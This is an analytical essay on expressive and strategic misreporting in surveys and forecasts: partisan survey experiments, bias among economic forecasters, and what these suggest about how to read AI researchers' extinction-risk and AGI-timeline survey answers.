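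*Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (Graham and Yair, 2022) reports a list experiment on the claim that Joe Biden won the 2020 election only because of fraud. The experiment produced an estimate that 52.7% of Republicans believed the claim, compared with 55.0% who agreed with it when asked directly. The difference has a standard error of five points, so the experiment could easily have missed misreporting by one Republican in twenty. List experiments can also understate misreporting when some people stop claiming a belief under anonymity and others admit to it for the first time, because the two groups cancel out.

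The clearest case of deliberate misreporting comes from a study of inauguration crowds. In January 2017, Donald Trump claimed that his inauguration had drawn a bigger crowd than Obama's. Schaffner and Luks (2018) showed people photographs of both crowds, labelled only A and B, and asked which had more people in it. About 15% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats chose the plainly emptier one. Respondents could see the answer without having to remember or infer anything, and Bullock and Lenz find the result hard to explain except as misreporting. The figure might have been higher if more people had known about the controversy, because anyone who did not recognize the photographs had no reason to lie.

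Schaffner and Luks asked another group which picture came from which inauguration, and 41% of Trump voters got it wrong. Many of them may have believed Trump and so matched the fuller picture to his name. The researchers could identify misreporting in the first group only because nobody could sincerely believe the wrong answer, which is rarely true of political questions. So far only studies of the inauguration crowds have used this technique.

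Official records provide a similar check on answers about what people have done. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, Shino, Smith and Uribe (2022) asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted and compared the answers with administrative data. A sizeable share of the Republicans who usually voted by post said they usually voted in person. Some may have misremembered, though this is less likely for people who had voted the same way in every recent election.

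### The pooled estimate

Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University and co-author of the paper on election fraud, collected the raw data from American experiments that used these techniques. The data cover 52 treatments in 44 studies, with about 250,000 answers from 71,000 respondents. He scored all the answers the same way, estimated the effect of each treatment and averaged the estimates. The gap between the parties' answers was about 19% of the scale under ordinary conditions and about 14% under treatments meant to reduce expressive answers, which is about a quarter smaller.

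| Technique | Evidence | Average fall in the partisan gap |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | 23 treatments | About 6 points, a third of the gap |
| Requests and pledges of honesty | 9 studies | About 2 points |
| Asking another question first | 12 studies | About 2 points, consistent in one article of five |
| List experiments | A few studies | None found, in any study |
| Implausible beliefs | Studies of the inauguration crowds | Strong evidence of misreporting, on one topic |
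| Checks against records | One article, on voting method | Strong evidence of misreporting, on one topic |

A five-point fall in the gap could come from 2.5% of each party switching from the flattering answer on a yes-or-no question, or from nearly everyone moving a little on a sliding scale, so it does not show that 5% of people were lying. Graham notes that the treatments may have been too weak to remove all expressive answers, in which case the true share is higher than a quarter. But some of the people who moved may have been thinking harder rather than answering more honestly, so a quarter could also be too high as an estimate of deliberate misreporting.

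The effects differ across studies by more than chance would explain. If they follow a bell curve around the average, the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from zero to about ten points. Evidence of expressive answers is strongest on the economy, guns, immigration and presidents' popularity, and weakest on COVID-19 and dating preferences. Most studies used one technique on one topic, so it is hard to tell whether topic causes these differences. Researchers also picked questions on which they expected partisan bias, yet the average Democratic and Republican answers still had a correlation of 0.81 across questions, which rose to 0.86 under treatment. The parties broadly agree on which answers are plausible, so partisanship explains a modest part of what people say, and only a modest part of that partisanship is expressive.

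Both leading explanations, deliberate misreporting and congenial inference, predict that strong partisans should give more expressive answers than weak ones, since they have more loyalty to express. The treatments cut the gap by 17% among people who only lean towards a party, 27% among weak partisans and 21% among strong ones. Educated people should also give more expressive answers, because they can better recognize which answer helps their side. But the treatments cut the gap by an estimated 5.8 points among people with no more than a high-school education and 4.4 points among those with graduate degrees, a difference that may be due to chance. Graham did find a difference by race, with the treatments removing nearly a third of the bias among white respondents and less than a tenth among Black respondents.

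Larger payments do not clearly narrow the partisan gap more. In the second experiment by Bullock and colleagues, $1 narrowed it most, but 75 cents narrowed it less than 10 cents did. Graham concludes that political scientists know expressive answers exist but have little idea why people give them.

### Paying for predictions

Graham and Yair had people bet on a future event, because nobody can look up the answer in advance and the event can later settle a dispute between people who trust different authorities. In late November 2020, while Trump was trying to overturn the election result, they asked Republicans who would be president on 21 January, and 26.6% said Trump. The same people then chose between two tickets for a $100 draw, one that would win if Trump was president on that date and one that would win if Biden was. The Trump ticket was chosen by 20.9%, so about a fifth of those who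 had predicted that Trump would stay in office did not think it was the more likely outcome.

In July 2021, there were rumours that Trump would return to the presidency by the end of August. This time Graham and Yair randomly assigned respondents either to make an ordinary prediction or to choose a ticket for a $500 draw. Among Republicans, 14.9% of the first group said that he would return, and 14.5% of the second group did. Most people who made these implausible predictions seem to have meant them, at least as a best guess. Only about half of those who endorsed the underlying claim of fraud were confident in it.

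The stakes in these bets were small. Assuming one winner, a $100 prize with about 1,050 entrants is worth roughly 10 cents per entrant on average, and so is a $500 prize with about 4,900. That is less than the 17 cents that moved answers in 2008. The choice of ticket also shows only which outcome a person thinks is more likely. Someone who privately gave Trump a 45% chance and someone who gave him 1% would both choose the Biden ticket, so the method would not reveal a person who said 30% but believed 10%.

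Graham's most recent test concerned partisan views of the economy. Between November 2024 and April 2025, as Trump returned to office, Democrats and Republicans swapped views by an unusually large margin. Such a change can look like posturing. Dolan (2025) reports in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* that Graham asked more than 2,800 American adults in April and May 2025 to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published. A randomly chosen group could earn $2 for a correct prediction.

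Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without payment and 0.38 with it, and the change in the gap was not statistically significant. When Graham counted only whether people expected things to get better, stay the same or get worse, the gap did not change at all. Payment did make people take longer and more likely to search for information, but the reasons they wrote down were much the same as those of unpaid respondents. Graham thinks the partisan gap was mostly genuine, but warns that one study cannot rule out small effects or show whether the result holds for other topics.

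In April 2020, Allcott and colleagues paid respondents for accurate predictions on two topics in the same survey. The partisan gap in predictions of Trump's approval rating for his handling of the pandemic fell by about half. The gap in predictions of new COVID-19 cases did not fall, and if anything grew. Payment may have made more difference to the approval predictions because forecasting a president's popularity is close to stating support for him.

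### Does it matter if people don't mean it?

Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, argue that the evidence for insincere answers on divisive subjects is limited and ambiguous. They also argue that when an experiment does get people to drop a convenient claim, the claim was often just one of several interchangeable justifications for a loyalty that hardly changes. Because that loyalty drives behaviour, someone who says an election was stolen without believing it may act much as a believer would. Malka and Adelman therefore reject some commentators' view that the early payment experiments were good news for democracy because voters who only pretend to believe false things can still act on what they know.

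The first argument depends partly on how expressive answering is defined. In their supplement, Malka and Adelman exclude honest guesses by people who don't know the unemployment figures and rely on their trust in their party. If a dollar makes such a person reconsider, the experiment has changed a weak but sincere belief. By this definition, some of the fall in the gap is not evidence of insincerity.

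There is some support for the second argument. In the 2008 experiment, people who gave more Democratic answers to the factual questions were more likely to plan to vote for Obama. A one-standard-deviation difference in answers went with a 22-point difference in the probability of voting for him among unpaid respondents, but only 13 points among paid ones. Bullock and colleagues infer that cheerleading in ordinary survey answers exaggerates the effect of beliefs on votes. Other political scientists argue that if unpaid answers predict votes better, they are the more useful measure, and that paying respondents does not make their answers more sincere.

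Partisans also act in ways that match what they say, even when doing so can harm their health or finances. Bullock and Lenz cite studies in which Republicans enrolled in Obama's health-insurance scheme at lower rates, parents seemed to vaccinate their children more readily when their own party held the presidency, and mutual-fund managers shifted about 7% of assets towards companies run by people of their own party, which lowered their returns. An earlier finding that people spend more after their party wins an election did not hold up when re-examined, because it relied mainly on anomalous data from one state in one year.

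Graham replies that a measure of belief should measure belief. A person who does not think the election was stolen is not a believer, even if he marches with people who are. But Graham does not think the paid answer is always the right one to use. If people reason in a partisan way in surveys, they probably do so when judging a president, and the unpaid answer may then be closer to the judgement that matters. For estimating what people have noticed about the world, the less partisan answer is better, whatever the cause of the partisanship. The same is true for estimating how likely an event is, because an answer that only reveals the speaker's loyalties is of little use. The expressive answer may be perfectly good for predicting which laws a person will support.

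### From party politics to AI

These experiments differ from AI forecasting in three ways. The participants were ordinary Americans, the questions were ones where everyone knows which answer suits which party, and most of the questions were about facts that could be checked.

People who make prominent AI forecasts have usually thought about the subject for years. This might make them less likely than survey respondents to improvise an answer that suits their side, but it also makes them more likely to have a definite view to misreport. Graham's finding on education gives no reason to think that clever or well-informed people are immune to answering insincerely, though a graduate degree is a poor proxy for a career in AI research.

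Party labels are old and familiar, and it is obvious which answer to an unemployment question a partisan would prefer. On AI, a campaigner who wants regulation might exaggerate the risk to alarm people or understate it to seem reasonable. Researchers who code answers by the side they favour would have to decide which of these counts as favouring regulation. If two camps misreported in the same direction, the misreporting would not show up as a gap between them.

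Whether an answer can be checked matters most, because payment, the technique with the most evidence behind it, depends on checking. Researchers could pay for predictions about next year's AI systems, as Graham paid for predictions about economic growth, but they could not pay in the same way for predictions about extinction by 2100. That leaves requests for honesty and preliminary questions, which have moved answers by about two points, and lists, which have shown no effect.

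Graham's average of a quarter describes the difference between two large groups, so it doesn't justify cutting one person's probability of catastrophe by a quarter. If one AI camp averaged 40% and another 5%, and a quarter of the gap between them were expressive, removing that quarter would shrink the gap from 35 points to about 26, which is still a large disagreement. We also can't tell from the experiments which camp should move, or by how much.

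Respondents in these studies were also mostly anonymous. A researcher who gives a probability under her own name may care more about pleasing an audience or protecting her reputation than about the few cents or dollars that these experiments offered. The strength of someone's allegiance also isn't much of a guide to how expressive their answers are. If AI camps resemble American parties in this respect, an outspoken campaigner's forecast should not be discounted for expressive answering any more than a mild sympathizer's.

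## Bias among professional forecasters

Professional economic forecasters may publish numbers that differ from what they really expect, because their livelihoods can depend on getting noticed as well as on accuracy, and because they have political views. Economists have often taken published forecasts as sincere, since forecasters, unlike most respondents in the survey experiments, put their names to their numbers, often for decades, and anybody can compare those numbers with official statistics. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, quote the economists Keane and Runkle, who reasoned that analysts' livelihoods depend on accuracy and that their numbers therefore measure their expectations.

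### Forecasts that win publicity

Business newspapers write about the economist who came closest to last year's growth figure and seldom mention the one who was furthest off. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), Laster, Bennett and Geoum model how this affects forecasts. In their model, all forecasters have the same information and agree on how likely each growth rate is. Employers pay them for keeping their errors small and for the publicity they get when they predict the correct figure, which is shared among everyone who predicted it.

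Suppose 40 forecasters all believe that growth has a 25% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 2% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If employers pay only for accuracy, all 40 forecast 2%. Now suppose employers pay only for publicity, as a prize split equally among the forecasters who turn out to be right. If all 40 forecast 2%, each has a 50% chance of winning a fortieth of the prize. The first to switch to 3% has a 25% chance of winning all of it, which is worth 20 times as much. Forecasters keep switching until 20 forecast 2%, ten forecast 1% and ten forecast 3%. A reader would think they disagree, although all 40 believe the same thing.

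When employers pay forecasters for both accuracy and publicity, those whose pay depends most on publicity make the forecasts furthest from the consensus (the average forecast). Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of American growth from 1976 to 1995, which the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* collected from 129 firms. Industrial corporations mostly want forecasts for their own planning, and their forecasts were on average 0.37 percentage points from the consensus. Forecasts by independent forecasters, who have to attract clients, were on average 0.82 points from it.

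Staying close to the consensus would have made nearly all of these firms more accurate. Only one of the 38 firms with long enough records beat the consensus over the whole period. Four beat it in the first half and ten in the second, but none beat it in both.

The evidence of strategy is indirect. The independent forecasters also made the largest errors, so some of them may have had worse models and believed them. The type of firm explains only about 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus. In a study of interest-rate forecasts that Laster and colleagues discuss, Ehrbeck and Waldmann found that when a forecaster went 0.1 percentage points above the previous month's consensus, the error rose by 0.056 to 0.079 points. These results fit both Laster and colleagues' view that forecasters knowingly give up accuracy to get attention and Ehrbeck and Waldmann's preferred psychological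 explanation, that forecasters are overconfident.

Laster and colleagues also mention a "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the card index in which journalists kept phone numbers. A forecaster who is always gloomy or always cheerful may gain attention, whether or not the forecasts prove right, because reporters know whom to call for each view. The paper's model excludes this effect, since forecasters in it win publicity only by being right.

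### Reputation and contests

Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that each forecaster has some private evidence, so even honest forecasts differ. An honest forecaster averages the public consensus and her own evidence, weighting each by its precision. They then compare two ways of rewarding her.

In the first case, the forecaster wants clients to think she is well informed. If they take her forecast at face value, she is tempted to move it towards the consensus, as with Ruth's date for human-level AI. This assumes she knows no more about her own ability than her clients do. If she knows she is good, she may instead be tempted to advertise her ability by exaggerating how far she differs from the consensus, because good forecasters have better evidence and so depart further from it.

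In the second, the forecaster who comes closest wins a prize. Moving slightly from her honest forecast, away from the consensus, hardly reduces her chance of being right but leaves her with fewer rivals, so everyone exaggerates. The table applies the two formulas to a consensus of 2% growth and private evidence that points to 4%. The contest column assumes a very large number of contestants.

| Precision of private evidence | Honest forecast | Shading to look well informed | Forecast in a contest |
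|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the consensus | 3.00% | 2.50% | 3.24% |
| A quarter of the consensus | 2.40% | 2.08% | 2.78% |

Contestants exaggerate proportionally more when their private evidence is weaker. In the second row, the honest forecaster moves 0.4 points from the consensus and the contestant moves almost twice as far. When private evidence is almost uninformative, honest forecasters stay close to the consensus, while contestants spread out over the whole range of outcomes that people think possible. Wide disagreement among forecasters may therefore mean that they know very little and are competing for attention.

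Past forecasts can be tested for exaggeration. An honest forecaster's errors should not depend on whether she went above or below the consensus, because she has already allowed for the weakness of her evidence. If her forecasts above the consensus usually turn out too high and those below it too low, she is exaggerating. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, most studies find this pattern, and it is strong among stock analysts who forecast company earnings. Keane and Runkle doubt its statistical significance, because one shock can make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Overconfidence would also produce this pattern.

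The organizers of some forecasting surveys withhold names so that economists can say what they really believe, but Ottaviani and Sørensen cite an analysis by Stark, who found that members of one such survey still respond to similar incentives.

### Party politics in growth forecasts

Neither model includes a forecaster who wants to help a political side. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, looked for political bias in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, which names its participants. They identified the party of 122 of the more than 300 economists who took part between 1986 and 2023, using campaign donations, voter registrations and past jobs with partisan groups. They then measured how the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' forecasts changed with the president's party. This removes any permanent difference between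 the groups, such as Republicans being more optimistic by temperament.

When a Republican was president, Republican forecasters predicted economic growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters did, a gap equal to 10% to 15% of average growth. Under Democratic presidents, the two groups' growth forecasts were nearly the same. Republicans also made larger errors under Republican presidents, so better information does not explain their higher forecasts. Forecasts of inflation, unemployment and interest rates showed no partisan gap.

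These economists had good reasons to be accurate, and a public record, but the gap lasted. One reason may be that a small bias takes a long time to detect from forecasters' scores. If a forecaster's errors are typically one percentage point, leaning 0.35 points too high raises her typical error only to about 1.06 points. An employer would need about 30 independent annual results to tell from her record alone that she was biased rather than unlucky, but a president serves for at most eight years.

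The researchers think the bias is sincere. Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025) quotes Lakdawala as saying that Republican economists "genuinely believe" tax cuts do more for growth than Democratic economists think they do. In support of this, Kay and colleagues found that Republican forecasters became more optimistic when tax cuts were in the news, as measured by Google searches. They attribute the lack of a gap in other forecasts to data quality. Growth is harder to predict than unemployment or inflation, so forecasters rely more on their existing beliefs, including political ones.

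That last point doesn't settle the question, because a deliberate bias is also hardest to notice in a noisy variable. The pattern across presidents is better evidence of sincerity. An economist who was cheering for her party would presumably understate growth under the other party's presidents as well as overstate it under her own party's, and the Republicans in this survey didn't. Lay respondents behave more like cheerleaders in this respect. In *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026), households' views of the national economy reverse sharply when the presidency changes parties, though their expectations about their own finances don't.

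When averaging forecasts, partisan bias is a worse problem than publicity-seeking. In the model by Laster and colleagues, forecasters who want to stand out scatter on both sides of the most likely outcome, so their average is unbiased if high and low surprises are equally likely. A belief about tax cuts shifts the forecasts of everyone who holds it in the same direction, so averaging those forecasts doesn't remove the bias.

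Credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, also show a political divide. Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2021), in *Partisan Professionals*, matched analysts to voter records and found that those who did not belong to the president's party lowered ratings more often than other analysts covering the same company in the same quarter. Differences between companies therefore can't explain the gap. Democratic and Republican analysts diverged sharply around the 2016 election, and the bias affected market prices. An analyst has little to gain politically from downgrading one company's debt, so sincere pessimism is the more natural explanation, though the comparison can't exclude other motives.

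### The Brexit forecasts

The closest thing to evidence of advocacy comes from Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In *Biased Forecasts and Voting* (2024), Bizzotto, Cipullo and Reslow model a forecaster who wants voters to choose Remain and also wants a reputation for honesty. People can check only the forecast for the option that wins. Since most people expected Remain to win, exaggerating the harm from leaving was safer than exaggerating the benefits of staying. In their numerical example, the forecaster starts lying about Leave once a Remain victory is worth about 1.9 times as much to her as a perfect reputation, and lies about Remain as well only when that victory is worth more than 15.4 times as much.

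Bizzotto and colleagues studied short-term growth forecasts that British forecasters published each month. They compared banks and other financial institutions, which stood to lose from Brexit, with forecasters who had less at stake. The two groups' forecasts for Remain did not differ detectably. For Leave, financial institutions overestimated the damage to growth by 0.73 percentage points more than the others did. Among the financial institutions, those that newspapers had historically quoted more often were too pessimistic by a further 0.4 points. The bias had nearly disappeared by the end of 2016.

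Banks may have sincerely been gloomier because they were more exposed to Brexit and so saw more of its dangers. Bizzotto and colleagues reply that exposure doesn't explain why the most quoted banks were the most wrong. They also found no similar gap between financial institutions and other forecasters after the attacks of 11 September 2001 or at the start of the 2008 financial crisis, so banks do not seem to be gloomier in every upheaval.

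The timing of the forecasts is a weakness. Few individual forecasts for a Leave outcome were available from before the vote, so the researchers used forecasts from July 2016, just after it, when forecasters could no longer influence the result. They argue that a forecaster who had lied would keep to the same forecast for a while to protect her reputation, and point out that the average forecast was the same just before the vote and just after. But sincere pessimists would also have kept their forecasts in July and revised them as better figures came in. The link with press coverage is the strongest sign of deliberate misreporting among these studies, but it is still circumstantial.

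### What changes when the subject is AI

Both strategic models depend on people learning the outcome, which they soon will for next year's growth but never could for human extinction. Of the motives that Laster and colleagues discuss, only the Rolodex motive would still apply to extinction forecasts, because it rewards a memorable position whether or not the position proves right. A person with this motive would give consistently high or consistently low figures, but so would a person with settled views.

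Publicity-seeking is also less likely to cancel out in forecasts of extinction risk than in forecasts of growth. Growth can be higher or lower than expected, but if most people in a group believe that the risk of extinction is 2%, someone who wants to stand out can go 98 points higher but only two points lower. A few such people would raise the mean substantially, even if equal numbers went each way.

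Sincere bias should also be larger. By Kay and colleagues' reasoning, prior beliefs matter most where evidence is poor. If a forecaster's evidence is a quarter as precise as her prior belief, as in the second row of the table above, the prior gets 80% of the weight in her estimate. Evidence about AI catastrophe may well be weaker than that. Long horizons seem to increase bias even in economics. In an early draft of the growth study, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) cite work by Corder, who found that American government agencies' short-term economic forecasts were unbiased but their long-term ones were severely biased.

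Employers' interests may matter more for AI than they did in the *Blue Chip* survey, where no main type of firm consistently forecast growth above or below the consensus. Most of those firms had no special stake in the growth figure. Laster and colleagues contrast their result with Ito's finding that exchange-rate forecasters leaned towards the rates that would benefit their own employers, such as importers or exporters. AI forecasters are in a position more like that of Ito's forecasters, because a forecast about AI can affect their employer's regulation or funding.

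The Brexit model applies directly to conditional forecasts. Suppose a campaigner says catastrophe has a 40% chance without a treaty and a 5% chance with one. If governments sign the treaty, nobody will see what would have happened without it, so an inflated 40% can't damage her reputation. Likewise, if legislators reject a safety law, nobody can check a lobbyist's prediction that it would have ruined the industry. In both cases, the forecast goes untested because it persuaded people.

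Economists could detect partisan bias because the presidency changes hands while many of the same forecasters stay in the survey. AI forecasters seldom face a comparable change. Their incentives do change when they move between an AI company and a campaign group, and one could compare their forecasts before and after. But people often make such moves because their views have already changed, so a different forecast afterwards would not show that the new employer caused it.

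## AI risk and timeline surveys: looking for signs of expressive answers

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about events that are decades away, if they happen at all, so most of the answers can't yet be checked against outcomes, as economists' growth forecasts can. Signs of expressive answers therefore have to be found in the answers themselves. The table lists three such signs, each of which also has an innocent explanation.

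| Sign | Why expressive answers might cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many answers at 0%, 50% or 100% | These numbers make a statement, such as "there is no danger" or "be afraid" | People round, and some write 50% to mean "no idea" |
| Answers follow camp more than knowledge | Members of a camp repeat its figure whatever they have read | People join a camp because of what they already believe |
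| Large shifts with wording | New wording changes what an answer conveys, even if the event is the same | People had no figure in mind and built one from the words in the question |

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed researchers publishing at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team emailed 19,874 people who had published at one of six conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

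In one of the survey's much-quoted questions, respondents estimate when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In another, they estimate the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Median probability of extinction or similar |
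|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

AI Impacts releases the answers without names, and no single respondent in a survey this large can expect to move the median much. Any misreporting is therefore more likely to come from allegiance than from a wish to change the published figure.

### Round numbers

The median probability of extinction doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion may have changed much less than that. Across all versions of the 2024 extinction question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median was only just 10%. If about 20 of the 1,489 respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%, probably to 5%, because few people answer 7% or 8%. When most people answer in round numbers, the median can stay the same for years and then jump.

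Portfolio also reports that 26% of respondents gave at least 25%, and that the mean was 18.2%. If the people below 10% averaged 3%, and those between 10% and 25% averaged 12%, the top 26% must have averaged about 53%. Answers around 50% are the hardest to interpret, because some of these respondents may want to raise the alarm, some may mean they have no idea, and others may really think the probability is about 50%.

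### Shifts with wording

The two columns of dates in the table contradict each other. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2024 it was 56 years later. As *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, the team asks some respondents about tasks and others about occupations. It assigns the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large.

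Allegiance doesn't explain the gap well either, because someone who wanted to signal that AI is coming soon would give an early date to both questions. More likely, many respondents had no date in mind and worked one out from what each question made them think of, an abstract machine in one case and jobs such as plumbing and surgery in the other. A campaigner who wants urgency can still quote 2042 and an opponent can quote 2098, and both will be reporting the survey accurately.

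The extinction question has a similar problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists three versions, which the team also assigns at random. One asks about extinction or similar disempowerment from any AI advances, another only about cases where humans are unable to control advanced AI, and the third only about the next 100 years. Extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the second includes the first. But in both 2022 and 2023 the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general, which may be because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Grace treats the closeness of the answers as a sign that they are robust. It does support a median of at least 5%, but it gives much less support to claims that depend on the difference between 5% and 10%.

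Karger and colleagues found a much larger shift. They gave some people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These respondents gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than those from the usual question. Grace replies that someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that she knows of only one study that found the effect, and that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those from researchers who haven't. Her first point is a good defence of the median, but such a large shift suggests that many people in the study had no settled belief to report.

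Small polls can contain contradictions too. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% (23 people) said that AGI already exists, but only 19.4% (20 people) said that current methods are enough to reach it. At least three respondents therefore contradicted themselves, perhaps through carelessness.

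### Do the questions steer the answers?

Some researchers think that AI Impacts' questions push people towards alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them take "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that ask people to assume high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asks about extinction without saying how it would happen. Other critics point to funding from effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

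Grace replied that at least one survey should measure whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. She also said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. In the FAQ, she adds that half of the respondents answer questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they see any mention of extinction.

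Dietterich's objection to assuming that high-level machine intelligence will arrive applies to only some of the survey questions. AI Impacts asks all respondents how good or bad the effects of such machines would be if they arrived, and the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2023. Someone who answers 5% but thinks there is only a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist puts the overall risk from them at 2.5%. The three extinction questions do not include the assumption.

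The 2016 survey helps show whether a survey can steer its respondents, because it included a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might be dangerous. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 20% for an extremely good one. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was unlikely to be broadly correct. So the respondents did not simply adopt the outlook of the people running the survey, although it is unknown how they would have answered without the passage.

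A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question that didn't mention extinction, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that of 3,718 coded answers, 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control, meaning the difficulty of making AI do what people want. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, and 5.1% were most worried about hype. A team member sorted the answers by hand, and other coders might have sorted them differently.

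This result is consistent with a median of 10%, because someone can think that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about harms they consider almost certain. AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns in a similar order. In 2024, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Karanam uses the London result to counter media hype about extinction, while AI Impacts has had funding from people who worry about extinction. Since two teams with such different outlooks got similar rankings, the researchers probably did not steer respondents toward them. But neither ranking shows whether the probabilities themselves are too high.

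### Camp and knowledge

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared what people knew about AI safety with how worried they were. The survey mostly invited authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 people responded, about 10% of those invited. Respondents fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an agent that might escape control.

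Many respondents knew little of the safety literature. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The respondents who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned, and Field infers that unfamiliarity lowers concern. But the terms come from the most worried camp's literature, which people who are already worried are more likely to read. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts. Familiarity with safety terms may therefore reflect a person's camp as much as their knowledge.

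In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) for the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and academics averaged 3.27. The safety group probably had only seven people, since every average Field gives for it is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7). Most of them came from a single fellowship. The two groups were much closer on whether advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation, one of the main technical premises of the case for worrying. Safety researchers averaged 3.71 on that question and academics 3.35. But the groups were far apart on another technical question, whether people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, so these results are weak evidence that the word "overstate" prompts people to express allegiance while technical questions measure their beliefs.

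In 2023, AI Impacts asked a larger sample how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome, the same as everyone else. If people gave numbers like 5% mainly to show that they belonged to the safety camp, those who had barely thought about the subject should have given lower ones.

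The 2024 answers on the pace of AI development also count against advocacy as the main explanation. Only 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly over the next five years, while 51% gave extinction or a similar outcome a probability of at least 10%. If similar people answered both questions, at least a third of those who gave 10% or more did not favour slowing down, so they had no reason to give a high number to promote a slowdown. Some may have wanted to promote safety research instead, since 72% of respondents wanted more of it.

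People who work on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit for leaders in the field surveyed its attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and nine gave 70% or more. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. AGI here meant automating more than 90% of jobs, which is easier than automating all of them.

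Critics objected that the organizers had invited people partly for their views and given them essays arguing for some of those views. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. The definition of the outcome also matters. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

Two features of the summit's answers suggest that attendees were doing more than expressing an allegiance. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so one answer explains about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation should be stronger if both answers mainly expressed the same allegiance. Attendees also leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the main worry of people who talk about p(doom), though one critic suggested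 that some of them may have misunderstood that question.

### Who answers, and who enters the field

In the 2024 survey, about 4% of the researchers invited are known to believe there is at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. Any claim about those who didn't reply depends on whether they resemble those who did.

AI Impacts tries to make the people who respond similar to those who don't. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and it paid participants about $50. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few left in protest at the later questions. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to reply, but only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in smarter-than-human machines. If all of these people had given high answers and AI Impacts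 had discarded them, the new median would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the original group. AI Impacts reports that this answer was 5%, the same as the original median.

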